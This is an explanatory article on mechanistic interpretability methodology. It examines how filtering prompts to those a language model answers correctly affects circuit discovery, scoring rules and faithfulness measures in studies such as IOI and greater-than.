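# Studying language model circuits only on prompts the model answers correctly

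## How a circuit is found and scored

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. For language models, the explanation is usually a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers pick a task, write many prompts for it and trace what happens inside the model on those prompts. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of prompts, and a common choice is to keep only those the model answers correctly.

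The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly continues with "Mary". But when a similar sentence introduces Courtney and Sara and ends "Courtney gave a bone to", the model gives a higher probability to "Courtney" than to the correct answer, "Sara". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traces this error through the model's components. A study of how the model does the task could include both sentences or only the one about Mary, which the model answers correctly.

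A success filter keeps a prompt for analysis only if the model answers it correctly, so it would drop the Courtney sentence. One argument for doing so comes from a reviewer's comment on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the companion post to the original IOI study. The reviewer argued that part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and that explaining good performance doesn't require explaining the noise. But the reviewer added that this depends on the explanation's purpose, because understanding failures requires more than an account of success.

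### Tokens, logits and the parts of the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for an interpretability library, shows these numbers for the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. "The" and "John" have logits of 15.38 and 15.35, and each has a probability under 5%.

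The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a gap of 2.74 makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John". The difference is negative on the Courtney sentence.

To continue the sentence well, the model has to favour a name over "the" or "them" and also favour the right name. Subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's isolates the second task, because a component that raises both names equally leaves the difference unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly for this reason. The measure also registers effects too small to change the model's top answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the difference can grow because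 an experiment lowered the wrong name's logit without raising the right name's.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads and MLPs all read from and add to the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers at each token's position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

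Only attention heads move information between positions. A head at the final "to" puts more weight on some earlier positions than on others (it "attends" to them) and copies information from them. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces on a particular prompt.

### Activation patching on one sentence

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the output by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. The TransformerLens notebook does this with sentences like the following.

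1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and save every activation. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is +3.34.
2. Write a counterfactual prompt, an altered version of the first. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". Still taken as Mary minus John, the logit difference is −3.20.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first run. This might be the residual stream at the position of the second name, just before layer 5.
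4. Let the later layers compute from there and read off the logit difference. If it stays near −3.20, the swapped activation carried nothing that bears on the choice of name. If it climbs to +3.34, it carried everything that separates the two prompts.
5. Repeat for every layer and position, and average over several pairs of sentences.

The average logit difference over the notebook's eight prompts is +3.55 on the original sentences and −3.55 on the counterfactuals. In the early layers, only a swap at the second name restores the answer, and it does so almost completely. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final "to". Swapping heads one at a time narrows the search to a small group of the 144 heads. MLPs other than the first hardly matter.

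The choice of counterfactual determines which components such an experiment can find. Both sentences above contain two people and a gift, so a component that only signals that a name should come next behaves the same on both, and the experiment can't detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda list alternatives. Changing the names but keeping the pattern of repetition shows where the model represents the names themselves, and replacing the repeated name with a third person's name shows which components depend on the repetition. Some earlier work added random noise to the input instead of writing a counterfactual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* advises against this because the noise may push the model into states unlike any that occurred in training.

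Copying activations from the original run into the counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. If the answer requires two components working together, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, but breaking either one ruins it. If each component is enough on its own, restoring either one brings the answer back, and breaking only one has no effect.

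This procedure assumes there is a correct answer to restore. The notebook defines the original run as the one that outputs the correct answer and the counterfactual run as the one that does not. On the Courtney sentence, the original run already favours the wrong name, so step 4 has no recovery to measure. Patching still works there, but the experiment has to treat the error as the behaviour to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind.

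### Running the circuit alone

Patching suggests which components matter. To test whether a proposed set of them is enough, researchers ablate the rest of the model, removing the information those other components carry. The crudest method sets each ablated component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), the original IOI study, therefore replaced each output with its mean over a set of reference prompts.

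The choice of reference prompts affected the results. The team first averaged over IOI sentences and found that ablating the heads that detect a repeated name had little effect, because the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one. They then switched to sentences with three different names, so that no name was repeated. Other studies insert the activation from a single counterfactual prompt instead of an average.

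To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it, give the model an ordinary prompt and read the output. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a dataset. Wang and colleagues measured it by comparing average logit differences. The full model averaged 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads averaged 0.46 less, so it reached 87% of the full model's score. They left all the MLPs running, so the test covers only the attention heads.

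An average like this can hide how the model does on single prompts, and it depends on which prompts are included. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so sentences like the one about Courtney were in the data but had almost no effect on the score.

### Two circuits in outline

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that confines a swap's effect to one route through the model. They first looked for the heads that act directly on the logits, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. The algorithm they arrived at is to find the names in the sentence, discount the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

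One group of heads detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Heads in the middle layers move this information to the final "to", where it shifts the attention of the last group, the "name movers", away from John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output.

The circuit also contains two heads that consistently lower the model's preference for the right answer, which may make confident mistakes less likely. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

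Applying the three steps by hand to the Courtney sentence gives "Sara". The steps are a correct algorithm for the task, but they are a wrong description of what GPT-2 small does with that sentence, and they don't show where the model departs from them.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) describe the second circuit in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Their task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32, and their counterfactual prompt changes the start year to 1701. Because many end years are acceptable, they replaced the logit difference with the total probability on years after the start year minus the total probability on the rest.

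In this circuit, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs then raise the probability of later years. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 do this for the years above the start year, the one in layer 11 does it for roughly the next fifty years, and the one in layer 8 works mostly through the other three. The score was 72.7% with counterfactual activations everywhere outside the circuit, compared with 81.7% for the full model. It fell to −36.6% when the circuit received the counterfactual input and the rest of the model was unchanged, so the circuit is necessary as well as largely sufficient.

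### Three charges against the filter

One of three objections to the success filter is that it inflates faithfulness. Removing prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree raises the average, and the prompts the model gets wrong seem to be of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested one hand-built and three automatically found IOI circuits under mean ablation. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. How much a filter can change the score depends on how many errors it removes. In the standard IOI data, fewer than 1% of prompts are errors, so filtering can barely change an overall average.

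Filtering out wrong answers may also hide failure mechanisms, the internal computations that lead the model to a wrong answer, because some errors follow a clear pattern. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and counted an answer as right only if the model generated the right name. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the gift was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. A filter would remove nearly all the prompts about keys, and so hide this pattern. Some errors, however, can be explained by a circuit found on right answers. When a prompt states the year a war ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small still wrongly favours later years, and Hanna and colleagues found that it does so through the same greater-than circuit.

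The remaining objection is that the filter leads researchers to claim too wide a scope, the set of prompts for which an explanation is supposed to hold. Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this themselves. In one of their prompts, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, an extra sentence says that "David had a good day", and the prompt ends with "Elizabeth decided to give a bone to". Both names now occur twice, so the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. On prompts of this kind, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The model was still right on about three prompts in four, by some means that the algorithm leaves out. Surprisingly, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit, run alone on such prompts, outperforms the full model.

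## How wrong answers are left out of the data

Researchers can keep a model's wrong answers out of a study at four points, the earliest of which is the choice of task. Someone who wants to explain how a model adds will choose a model that can add, so abilities that the model lacks, or has only in part, never enter the data.

Researchers next choose templates (sentence patterns with slots) and the words that fill them. These choices exclude some wordings, possibly by accident, along with any errors those wordings would have caused. For example, leaving "the keys" out of the word list would have removed about two thirds of GPT-2 small's errors on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's IOI prompts before the model had answered any of them.

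Once the model has answered, researchers can drop the individual prompts it got wrong, which is the success filter in the strict sense. They can also set a minimum margin, keeping a prompt only if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one by a set amount. If they have already dropped the wrong answers, the margin removes only prompts that the model answered correctly but nearly got wrong.

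Authors who use a success filter can report its retention rate, the share of candidate prompts that it keeps. They can't report such a rate for the two earlier choices, which left out tasks they never tried and sentences they never wrote.

### Choosing the task and the wording

The IOI and greater-than studies select prompts by task and wording, then average over all the prompts that remain. Neither study's account of its dataset includes a step that drops prompts because the model got them wrong, though at least one later paper cites the IOI study as a precedent for this success filter.

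Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI) because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it. They don't give the model's accuracy as a reason. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots with random names, places and objects. Every name is a single token, so one logit represents it. Every sentence introduces two people in the opening clause, and one gives something to the other in the main clause.

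The 700 or so sentences on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name count towards the average logit difference. The patching experiments also used random samples from the same supply of sentences, so the search for the circuit did not exclude wrong answers.

There were few errors to leave out partly because of the templates. Errors became far more common when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other person's name. If they had included such sentences from the start, their data would have contained many more wrong answers, and they would have had to decide what to do with them.

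In the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues were more explicit about choosing a task to suit the model. Even larger models often struggle with mathematics, and GPT-2 small is less capable than they are, so the researchers designed a simple task to bring out a mathematical behaviour and then checked that the model showed it. They used a single template, the sentence about the war, and replaced "war" with any of 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "dynasty" or "pilgrimage".

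Hanna and colleagues also excluded some years for two reasons. First, they removed every year that forms a single token. GPT-2 reads 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", but it reads common years such as 1700 as one. In ordinary text the model therefore never receives "17" followed by a separate "00", so testing it on that continuation would be unfair.

The second reason was the range of possible answers. They wanted every prompt to have at least one right and one wrong ending available, so they removed the highest and lowest remaining start year in each century. If a war began in 1799, for example, no two-digit ending is late enough. (The paper gives the range of years inconsistently, as the centuries 11 to 17 in one place and as the years 1000 to 1899 in another.)

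Both exclusions depend on the tokeniser and the calendar, not on the model's answers. Hanna and colleagues then averaged the scores over all 10,000 prompts. The scores had a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points, so the data still included prompts that the model handled much less well than average. For the patching, they used only 490 prompts to save computation, choosing five for each start year.

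Later work has made choosing an easy task a general recommendation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a standard set of tasks and models for comparing interpretability methods. They hold that a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task well, on both the original and the counterfactual prompts. They also link the popularity of IOI to the fact that even small models do it accurately.

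The benchmark's measurements show how much this recommendation excludes. GPT-2 small generates the right name on 92% of the IOI prompts. It correctly answers none of the addition problems, 10% of the subtraction problems, 6% of the multiple-choice questions about colours, and 3% of the school science questions. The benchmark therefore scores circuits in GPT-2 small only for IOI, which leaves out whatever the model does when it fails at addition.

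*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that automates the same judgement and brings together thirteen methods for finding circuits. When a user loads a dataset from the public repository Hugging Face, the library grades it before running a search. Its checks include whether the model answers correctly often enough, whether the logit difference gives a usable signal, whether each answer is a single token, and whether the classes are balanced. The user receives a green, yellow or red verdict with suggested fixes. Yellow means the search may give noisy results, and red means the dataset is unsuitable.

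CircuitKIT's accuracy check applies to the dataset as a whole and does not remove individual prompts that the model gets wrong. By default, the library drops a pair only if the prompt and its counterfactual have different numbers of tokens, so wrong answers stay in a dataset that passes. The check still discourages users from studying errors, because low accuracy counts against a dataset. Someone who collected prompts because the model fails on them would presumably get a warning.

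### Dropping prompts one at a time

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits that four language models use to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the model completes correctly, to reduce noise and capture only the components behind correct answers. They sampled 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations to find the circuit, and another 100 to test it. Both numbers and the result had to be single tokens, which limits them to between 0 and 1,000 for the main model, Llama3-8B.

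Later in the study, Nikankin and colleagues also used only correctly answered prompts to train and test simple classifiers that read the answer off the model's activations. They used correctly answered prompts again when they ablated groups of neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. They separately examined when and why the mechanism fails, but they looked for the failure in a circuit found using only correct answers.

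A fixed quota of 100 prompts doesn't show how many candidates the filter rejected, and that number can vary greatly between models. On sums of up to two digits, Mueller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B got 4% of additions and 12% of subtractions wrong, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model, got 63% and 71% wrong. The same filter would therefore discard most of Qwen's prompts but few of Llama's.

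Nikankin and colleagues cite two earlier studies as precedents for their rule, one of them the IOI paper. The IOI data also consisted almost entirely of right answers, but this was because Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that were easy for the model. They didn't use the model's answers to decide which sentences to keep, so the remaining errors stayed in the data. The IOI paper is therefore a precedent for studying a task with very few errors, but not for removing errors from a task that has them.

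Mueller and colleagues apply a stricter filter in one part of their benchmark, MIB. One track of MIB compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a single concept, or "causal variable", inside a model. An example of a causal variable is whether an addition carries a one, as 17 + 25 does and 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, then replacing its value in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

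For this track, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model gets the base prompt (here 17 + 25) or any of the counterfactuals used with it wrong. The share they keep therefore can't exceed the model's accuracy on the hardest of those prompts, and counterfactuals are sometimes much harder than the originals. Gemma-2 2B answers all the original colour questions in the public test set correctly, but its accuracy falls to 70% when random letters replace A, B, C and D as option labels. A filter on the base prompts alone would drop nothing, but MIB's rule drops at least 30% of the examples that use this counterfactual.

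The loss is larger on the easier of the benchmark's two sets of science questions. Gemma-2 2B gets 79% of the original questions right, but only 55% when both the labels and the position of the right answer change. At most 55% of the examples with that counterfactual can therefore be kept, and fewer will be if the model gets some altered questions right but their originals wrong.

The circuit track appears to have no such filter. Mueller and colleagues describe it only for the causal-variable track, and it would remove every example from the circuit track's IOI task, because the counterfactual prompts there have no correct answer. Each one replaces the repeated name with a third person's. In one example, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and then Bob offers a nail to somebody, who could be either Nick or John.

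The paper's description of possible extensions also gives a hint that the circuit track includes wrong answers. It suggests that the causal-variable track might later cover cases where models fail, and likens this to one of the circuit track's scores, which rewards a circuit for matching the full model even where the model's behaviour is undesirable. If the circuit track does include wrong answers, they make up about one in five of Llama-3.1 8B's answers to the harder science questions.

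### From 20,000 pairs to fewer than 5,000

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) gives the numbers for every stage of selection. It examines whether models have a circuit for telling if the next noun should be animate (a living or intentional being) or inanimate (anything else). After "The victim was examined by the", a reader expects a person, such as a doctor. After "The victim was blinded by the", a thing or an event, such as a flash, is more likely. The two prompts in each pair differ only in their verb.

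Punzo and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to generate ten groups of words, each with 20 nouns for the victim's slot, ten verbs that call for a person and ten that call for a thing. All the combinations make 20,000 pairs of prompts. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each prompt made sense, and 16,305 pairs passed. Patching requires both prompts in a pair to line up token by token, so they kept only the 9,532 pairs whose noun and verb are single tokens in all four models they planned to study.

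The success filter was the first step to use the four models' answers. For each prompt, Punzo and colleagues took the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events. A positive score means the model favours nouns for people. A pair of prompts passes if the score is above zero on the first and below zero on the second. The four models passed between 45% and 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

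| Model | Pairs kept | Retention rate (of 9,532) | Kept pairs with a margin above 0.5 | Pairs kept when the answers are proper names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 49.5% | 4,700 | 2,416 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 | 49.7% | 4,703 | 926 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 | 45.9% | 4,339 | 4,233 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 | 45.1% | 4,254 | 1,378 |

The filter keeps only the pairs a model answers correctly, so each model's accuracy on them is 100% regardless of how well it handles animacy. The retention rate is a better indication of that ability, and the filter removed more than half of the usable data. Punzo and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. Their circuits don't explain the failures, and the results can't show how widely the mechanism operates across the full dataset. They also call the filter standard practice but don't count how many studies use it.

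A pair can fail the pass rule even when the verb shifts the model's preference in the right direction. For example, if a model scores +2 on the sentence about examining the victim and +0.5 on the one about blinding, the pair fails because the second score is still above zero. A model that generally favours nouns for people, or nouns for things, would fail many pairs this way. A model may therefore respond to animacy in some of the discarded pairs, possibly through the same mechanism as in the pairs it passes.

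After the success filter, Punzo and colleagues applied a margin threshold of 0.5. They define the margin as the first score minus the second, so the imaginary pair above, with a margin of 1.5, would pass the threshold even though it fails the success filter. The threshold removed only 21 to 46 pairs per model, all from the pool from which they drew the 500 pairs for finding the circuit.

They tested the circuit on all the other pairs that had passed the success filter, so the test at least covers cases in which the model only just succeeds. One such pair is "The program was reviewed by the" and "The program was encrypted by the", where the margin is below 0.1 in every model. Applying the threshold to the test pairs as well would have had little effect, since about 99% of the kept pairs clear it.

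The four models tend to succeed and fail on the same pairs. Of the 9,532 pairs, 3,076 passed in all four models. Fewer than 500 would have done so if success in one model were unrelated to success in another. This suggests that something about the sentences themselves makes them easy or hard. Filtering out the hard ones changes the kind of sentence the study covers, as well as the number.

Punzo and colleagues repeated their search on the 3,076 shared pairs and found largely the same circuits, so the circuits don't depend much on selecting prompts separately for each model. But both selections contain only prompts the models answered correctly, so the comparison can't show how including the failures would have changed the circuits.

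Which pairs pass also depends on the answers the researchers compare. To test whether the circuits carry over to related tasks, Punzo and colleagues replaced the nouns with about 100 names of people and about 100 names of places, organisations, products and works. They changed the prompts only by cutting the final "the", so that a name could follow. Gemma passed nearly as many pairs as before, but Llama passed only 926 instead of 4,734, which means that at least four in five of its earlier successes became failures.

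## What counts as a correct answer

When Punzo and colleagues went from 4,734 pairs for Llama to 926, they mainly changed which answers they compared and kept the prompts almost the same. Every success filter depends on a choice like this, because researchers need a rule that turns the model's next-token probabilities into a pass or a fail.

Greedy scoring counts a prompt as answered correctly only if the model generates the right answer when it always takes its most probable next token. Ranked-choice scoring counts it as answered correctly if the right answer scores highest among a fixed list of candidates. Some studies require only a positive logit difference, meaning the right answer has a higher logit than one chosen wrong answer. If a prompt has many acceptable answers, researchers can add up their probabilities and compare the total with that of the wrong answers.

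When the answer is a single token, greedy scoring, ranked-choice scoring and a positive logit difference vary only in how many other tokens the correct answer must outscore. Greedy scoring requires it to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Ranked-choice scoring requires it to outscore the other candidates on the list, and a positive logit difference requires it to outscore one other token. A prompt that passes greedy scoring therefore passes the other two, but many prompts pass the easier rules and fail greedy scoring.

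The length of the list of candidate answers also affects how many prompts count as correct. Zhang and colleagues tested a small four-layer model on naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation. They counted a prompt as correct if the model ranked the right name above 13 wrong ones, which it did on 6,464 of 10,000 prompts. If they had compared the right name with only one of the 13, at least as many prompts would have passed. In IOI the list usually contains just the two names in the sentence, so ranked-choice scoring and a positive logit difference are the same rule, apart from ties.

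### One model, several accuracies

Mueller and colleagues used greedy and ranked-choice scoring for the models in MIB. On IOI, GPT-2 small gets 92% by greedy scoring and 100% by ranked choice, while Llama-3.1 8B gets 71% and 100%. A greedy filter would therefore drop 29% of Llama's prompts, although Llama prefers the right name to the wrong one on practically all of them. Greedy scoring also makes Llama look worse at IOI than GPT-2 small, even though Llama has about 65 times as many parameters.

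In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, even though it ranked that name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. On a prompt with exactly these average values, the wrong name would have a probability of about 1.4%, and roughly half of the total probability would go to other tokens.

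Usually many tokens share that half of the probability, so the right name still comes first. But suppose the model gives 35% to "the", 30% to "Mary" and 1% to "John" on one prompt. The logit difference between the names is 3.4, close to the average, so the prompt easily passes ranked-choice scoring, but it fails greedy scoring because the model writes "the".

It's debatable whether the model makes an error when it continues "John gave a drink to" with "the". The next word could be "waiter", and the continuation doesn't show that the model confused Mary with John. A greedy filter throws away such prompts, although the model seems to have chosen well between the two names and the prompts could help explain how it does so. Ranked-choice scoring keeps them, so researchers who want to explain what the model writes would be studying prompts on which it would have written something else.

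The first token of a reply to a multiple-choice question may not show which option the model chose. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that the most probable first token may not be one of the answer letters. It also describes a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". A scorer that reads only the first token counts this as option A, so the prompt passes if A is right, even though the model picked C.

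Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on IOI depend on what counts as correct. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7%. They had the model greedily generate three tokens, then compared the first one made of letters or digits with the right name. Under this rule, continuing with "the" counts as an error, just as giving the wrong name does. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the same model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts.

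| Source | Rule | GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| *From Correlation to Cause* | Right name above wrong name | 100% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Ranked choice | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Right name above wrong name | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right name above wrong name | 99.1% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Greedy | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Greedy, first word within three tokens | 79.7% |

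The prompts differ between these studies, so the rule doesn't account for the whole range. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts include the troublesome "keys", for example. But the studies that directly compare the two names report similar scores. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six scored between 98.9% and 99.8%, so a filter based on this comparison would remove almost no prompts for any of them.

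The scoring rule also matters in arithmetic. Llama-3.1 8B gets 88% of MIB's subtraction problems right by greedy scoring. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the whole numbers from 0 to 99 instead, the model got 94.4% of the public test problems right (944 of 1,000), which cut the error rate by more than half. Under the same ranking rule, the model made only seven errors on the addition test set, too few for a reliable estimate, so they left addition out.

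Their rule also limited which models they could use. Llama's tokenizer encodes a number such as 42 as a single token, but the Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 tokenizers split it into digits, so a list of single-token answers doesn't work for those two models. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested subtraction only on Llama.

### A task with many right answers

Hanna and colleagues gave each greater-than prompt a graded score instead of sorting the prompts into successes and failures. The score, called the probability difference, is the probability on later years minus the probability on the rest, and it runs from −100% to 100%. It averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points.

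Anyone who applies a success filter to this task has to decide what counts as success. One option is to check only the most probable year, but that would remove no prompts, because GPT-2 small's top answer was right on all of them. Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their study of errors for this reason. Even among the model's top five answers, 98.6% were right.

Another option is to set a minimum probability difference. Hanna and colleagues' average and standard deviation put an upper limit on how many prompts could fall below a given minimum. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of scores at least *a* below the average is at most *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the standard deviation. A minimum of zero is 81.7 percentage points below the average, so it would remove at most about 5% of the prompts. A minimum of 50% could remove up to 27%, and a minimum of 80% could remove nearly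 all of them.

A high minimum might also remove more of the prompts with start years late in the century. GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year. A war that began in 1795 has only four acceptable end years, so some of that probability may fall on unacceptable ones.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses pairs of prompts with different answers, and keeps a pair only if the model prefers the first prompt's answer when run on the first prompt. Its experiments then edit the model's activations on that prompt and check whether the model now prefers the second prompt's answer. The filter keeps 90% to 98% of the pairs for IOI and for a task about gendered pronouns, but only 57% to 77% for greater-than.

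The paper attributes the lower figure to the model's weaker ability on greater-than. The rule may also lower it. If the first prompt's war began in 1732 and the second prompt's answer is 80, then 80 is also a correct ending for the first prompt. A model that prefers it would fail the filter without making a mistake.

A model can give right answers without doing the task. One that always answered 99 would be right on every greater-than prompt without using the start year, and a success filter would keep all of its prompts. To guard against this, Hanna and colleagues added a second score, cutoff sharpness. It is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. For 1732, this is the probability of 33 minus that of 31. Cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. Because zero is less than one standard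 deviation below the average, a filter that required positive sharpness could remove many prompts on which the top answer is right.

Studies also differ in how they combine many acceptable answers. Hanna and colleagues added up probabilities, whereas Punzo and colleagues averaged logits over hundreds of nouns. The two methods can disagree. Suppose two nouns for people have logits of 10 and 0, and two nouns for things both have logits of 6. The average logit is 5 for people and 6 for things, but the nouns for people are together about 27 times as probable, because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. Adding up probabilities therefore gives most of the weight to the few answers the model is likely to produce, instead of weighting every noun equally as averaging logits does.

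### When both prompts have to pass

A success filter can check the model's answer to a prompt, its counterfactual or both. The greater-than and IOI filter just described checks only the original prompt, because an edit can't shift the model away from an answer it didn't prefer. But if the model gets the counterfactual wrong, the activations researchers copy from it may not carry the right answer. When the edit fails to produce that answer, they can't tell whether they edited the wrong place or the model never had the answer. This is a reason to require success on both prompts, as MIB does when it tests methods for locating causal variables.

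Llama-3.1 8B gets 79% of MIB's harder science questions (the ARC Challenge set) right, and 69% when random letters replace the usual option labels. A pair passes only if the model answers both versions correctly, so at most 69% of pairs can pass. The fewest pass if the model never fails both versions of a question. Then 21% of pairs fail on the original and another 31% on the altered version, which leaves 48%.

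If the accuracies on the two versions are *a* and *b*, the share of pairs that pass lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, about 55% of Llama's pairs would pass. The true share is probably higher, since a model that hasn't learned the answer is likely to do poorly on both versions. But the two accuracies don't determine the exact share, so researchers have to count the pairs that pass and report the number.

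Adding counterfactuals widens the range. If each question also had to pass with a second counterfactual on which Llama scored 69%, the maximum share of questions kept would still be 69%, but the minimum would fall to 17%.

The second test is sometimes very easy to pass. Hanna and colleagues' counterfactual for the greater-than task changes the start year to 1701, so every ending from 02 to 99 is correct.

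### What a paper has to state

If a paper about Llama and IOI reports only that it used prompts the model answered correctly, readers can't tell whether its filter dropped 29% of the prompts or almost none. Zhang and colleagues give enough detail for someone else to repeat their split. For IOI, they state that the model's answer is whichever of the two names has the higher logit, and that a tie goes to the token with the lower number in the model's vocabulary. They also report the numerical precision (32 bits) and the result, 884 wrong answers and 99,116 right ones.

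Exact ties between logits should be very rare at 32-bit precision. But researchers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625. In the TransformerLens example, "the" had a logit of 15.38 and "John" had 15.35. Both would round to 15.375 in bfloat16, and the tie rule would decide which one ranked higher. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the correct name in their close study of the IOI circuit, but in favor of the candidate listed first in the multiple-choice and subtraction tasks.

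To apply the same filter to the same prompts, another researcher would need to know:

- which tokens count as right, and which tokens they have to beat;
- for greedy scoring, how many tokens the model generates and how the scorer picks the answer out of them;
- for a graded score, the formula and the minimum;
- the tie rule and the numerical precision;
- whether the original prompt, the counterfactual or both have to pass;
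- how many prompts or pairs there were before and after the filter, for each model.

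## What the filter does to faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score is an average over the prompts that remain after any filter, so the filter can change it without any change to the circuit. A common formula, which Mueller and colleagues use in MIB, combines three scores:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a score such as the logit difference, and the baseline is the model's score with every component ablated. Faithfulness is 0 for a circuit that scores the same as the baseline and 1 for one that matches the full model's score. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

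The original IOI study's figure of 87% amounts to using a baseline of zero. With a baseline of 1, the same averages (3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model) would give 82%, and with a baseline of −1 they would give 90%.

The baseline depends on the ablation. If researchers replace every activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt, the model produces its output for that prompt. In the TransformerLens example, the logit difference was +3.34 on the original sentence and −3.20 on the counterfactual. A circuit that gives Mary and John equal logits has a logit difference of 0, so its faithfulness would be 0.49.

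### Averaging before or after dividing

With many prompts, researchers can average each score over all the prompts and then divide, which gives a ratio of averages. They can also divide on each prompt and then average, which gives an average ratio. The IOI study reported a ratio of averages, and Punzo and colleagues reported an average ratio for their animacy circuits.

The average ratio becomes unstable when the full model's score on a prompt is close to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the model's logit difference is +4 on each of nine prompts and +0.01 on a tenth. A circuit gives +3.6 on each of the nine and +0.5 on the tenth. The ratio of averages is 0.91, but the average ratio is 5.81, because on the tenth prompt the circuit's score is 50 times the model's.

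If the model's score is below the baseline, a higher ratio no longer means a better answer. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the model scores −2. A circuit that scores −4 is more wrong than the model but gets a ratio of 2, while a circuit that scores +2 answers correctly but gets −1. A circuit that reproduces the −2 exactly still gets 1, so the ratio makes sense on a single failed prompt. But across prompts, ratios of −1 and 3 average to 1, which looks like a perfect score.

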